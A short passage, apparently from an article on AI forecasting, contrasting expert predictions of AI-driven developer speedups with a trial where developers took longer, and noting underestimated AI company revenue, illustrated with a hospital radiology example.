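There are far fewer such questions about work, and forecasters have erred in both directions on them. Before METR's first developer trial, economists predicted that AI would cut developers' time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers took 19% longer with AI. But Lifland and Kokotajlo note that respondents to the AI 2025 survey underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

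Selling AI is much easier than replacing a worker with it, which may be why forecasters erred in opposite directions. A hospital can pay every year for a useful program that flags possible strokes and still need someone to examine patients, talk to surgeons and sign the report. The purchase adds to AI revenue immediately, but the hospital may keep hiring radiologists.
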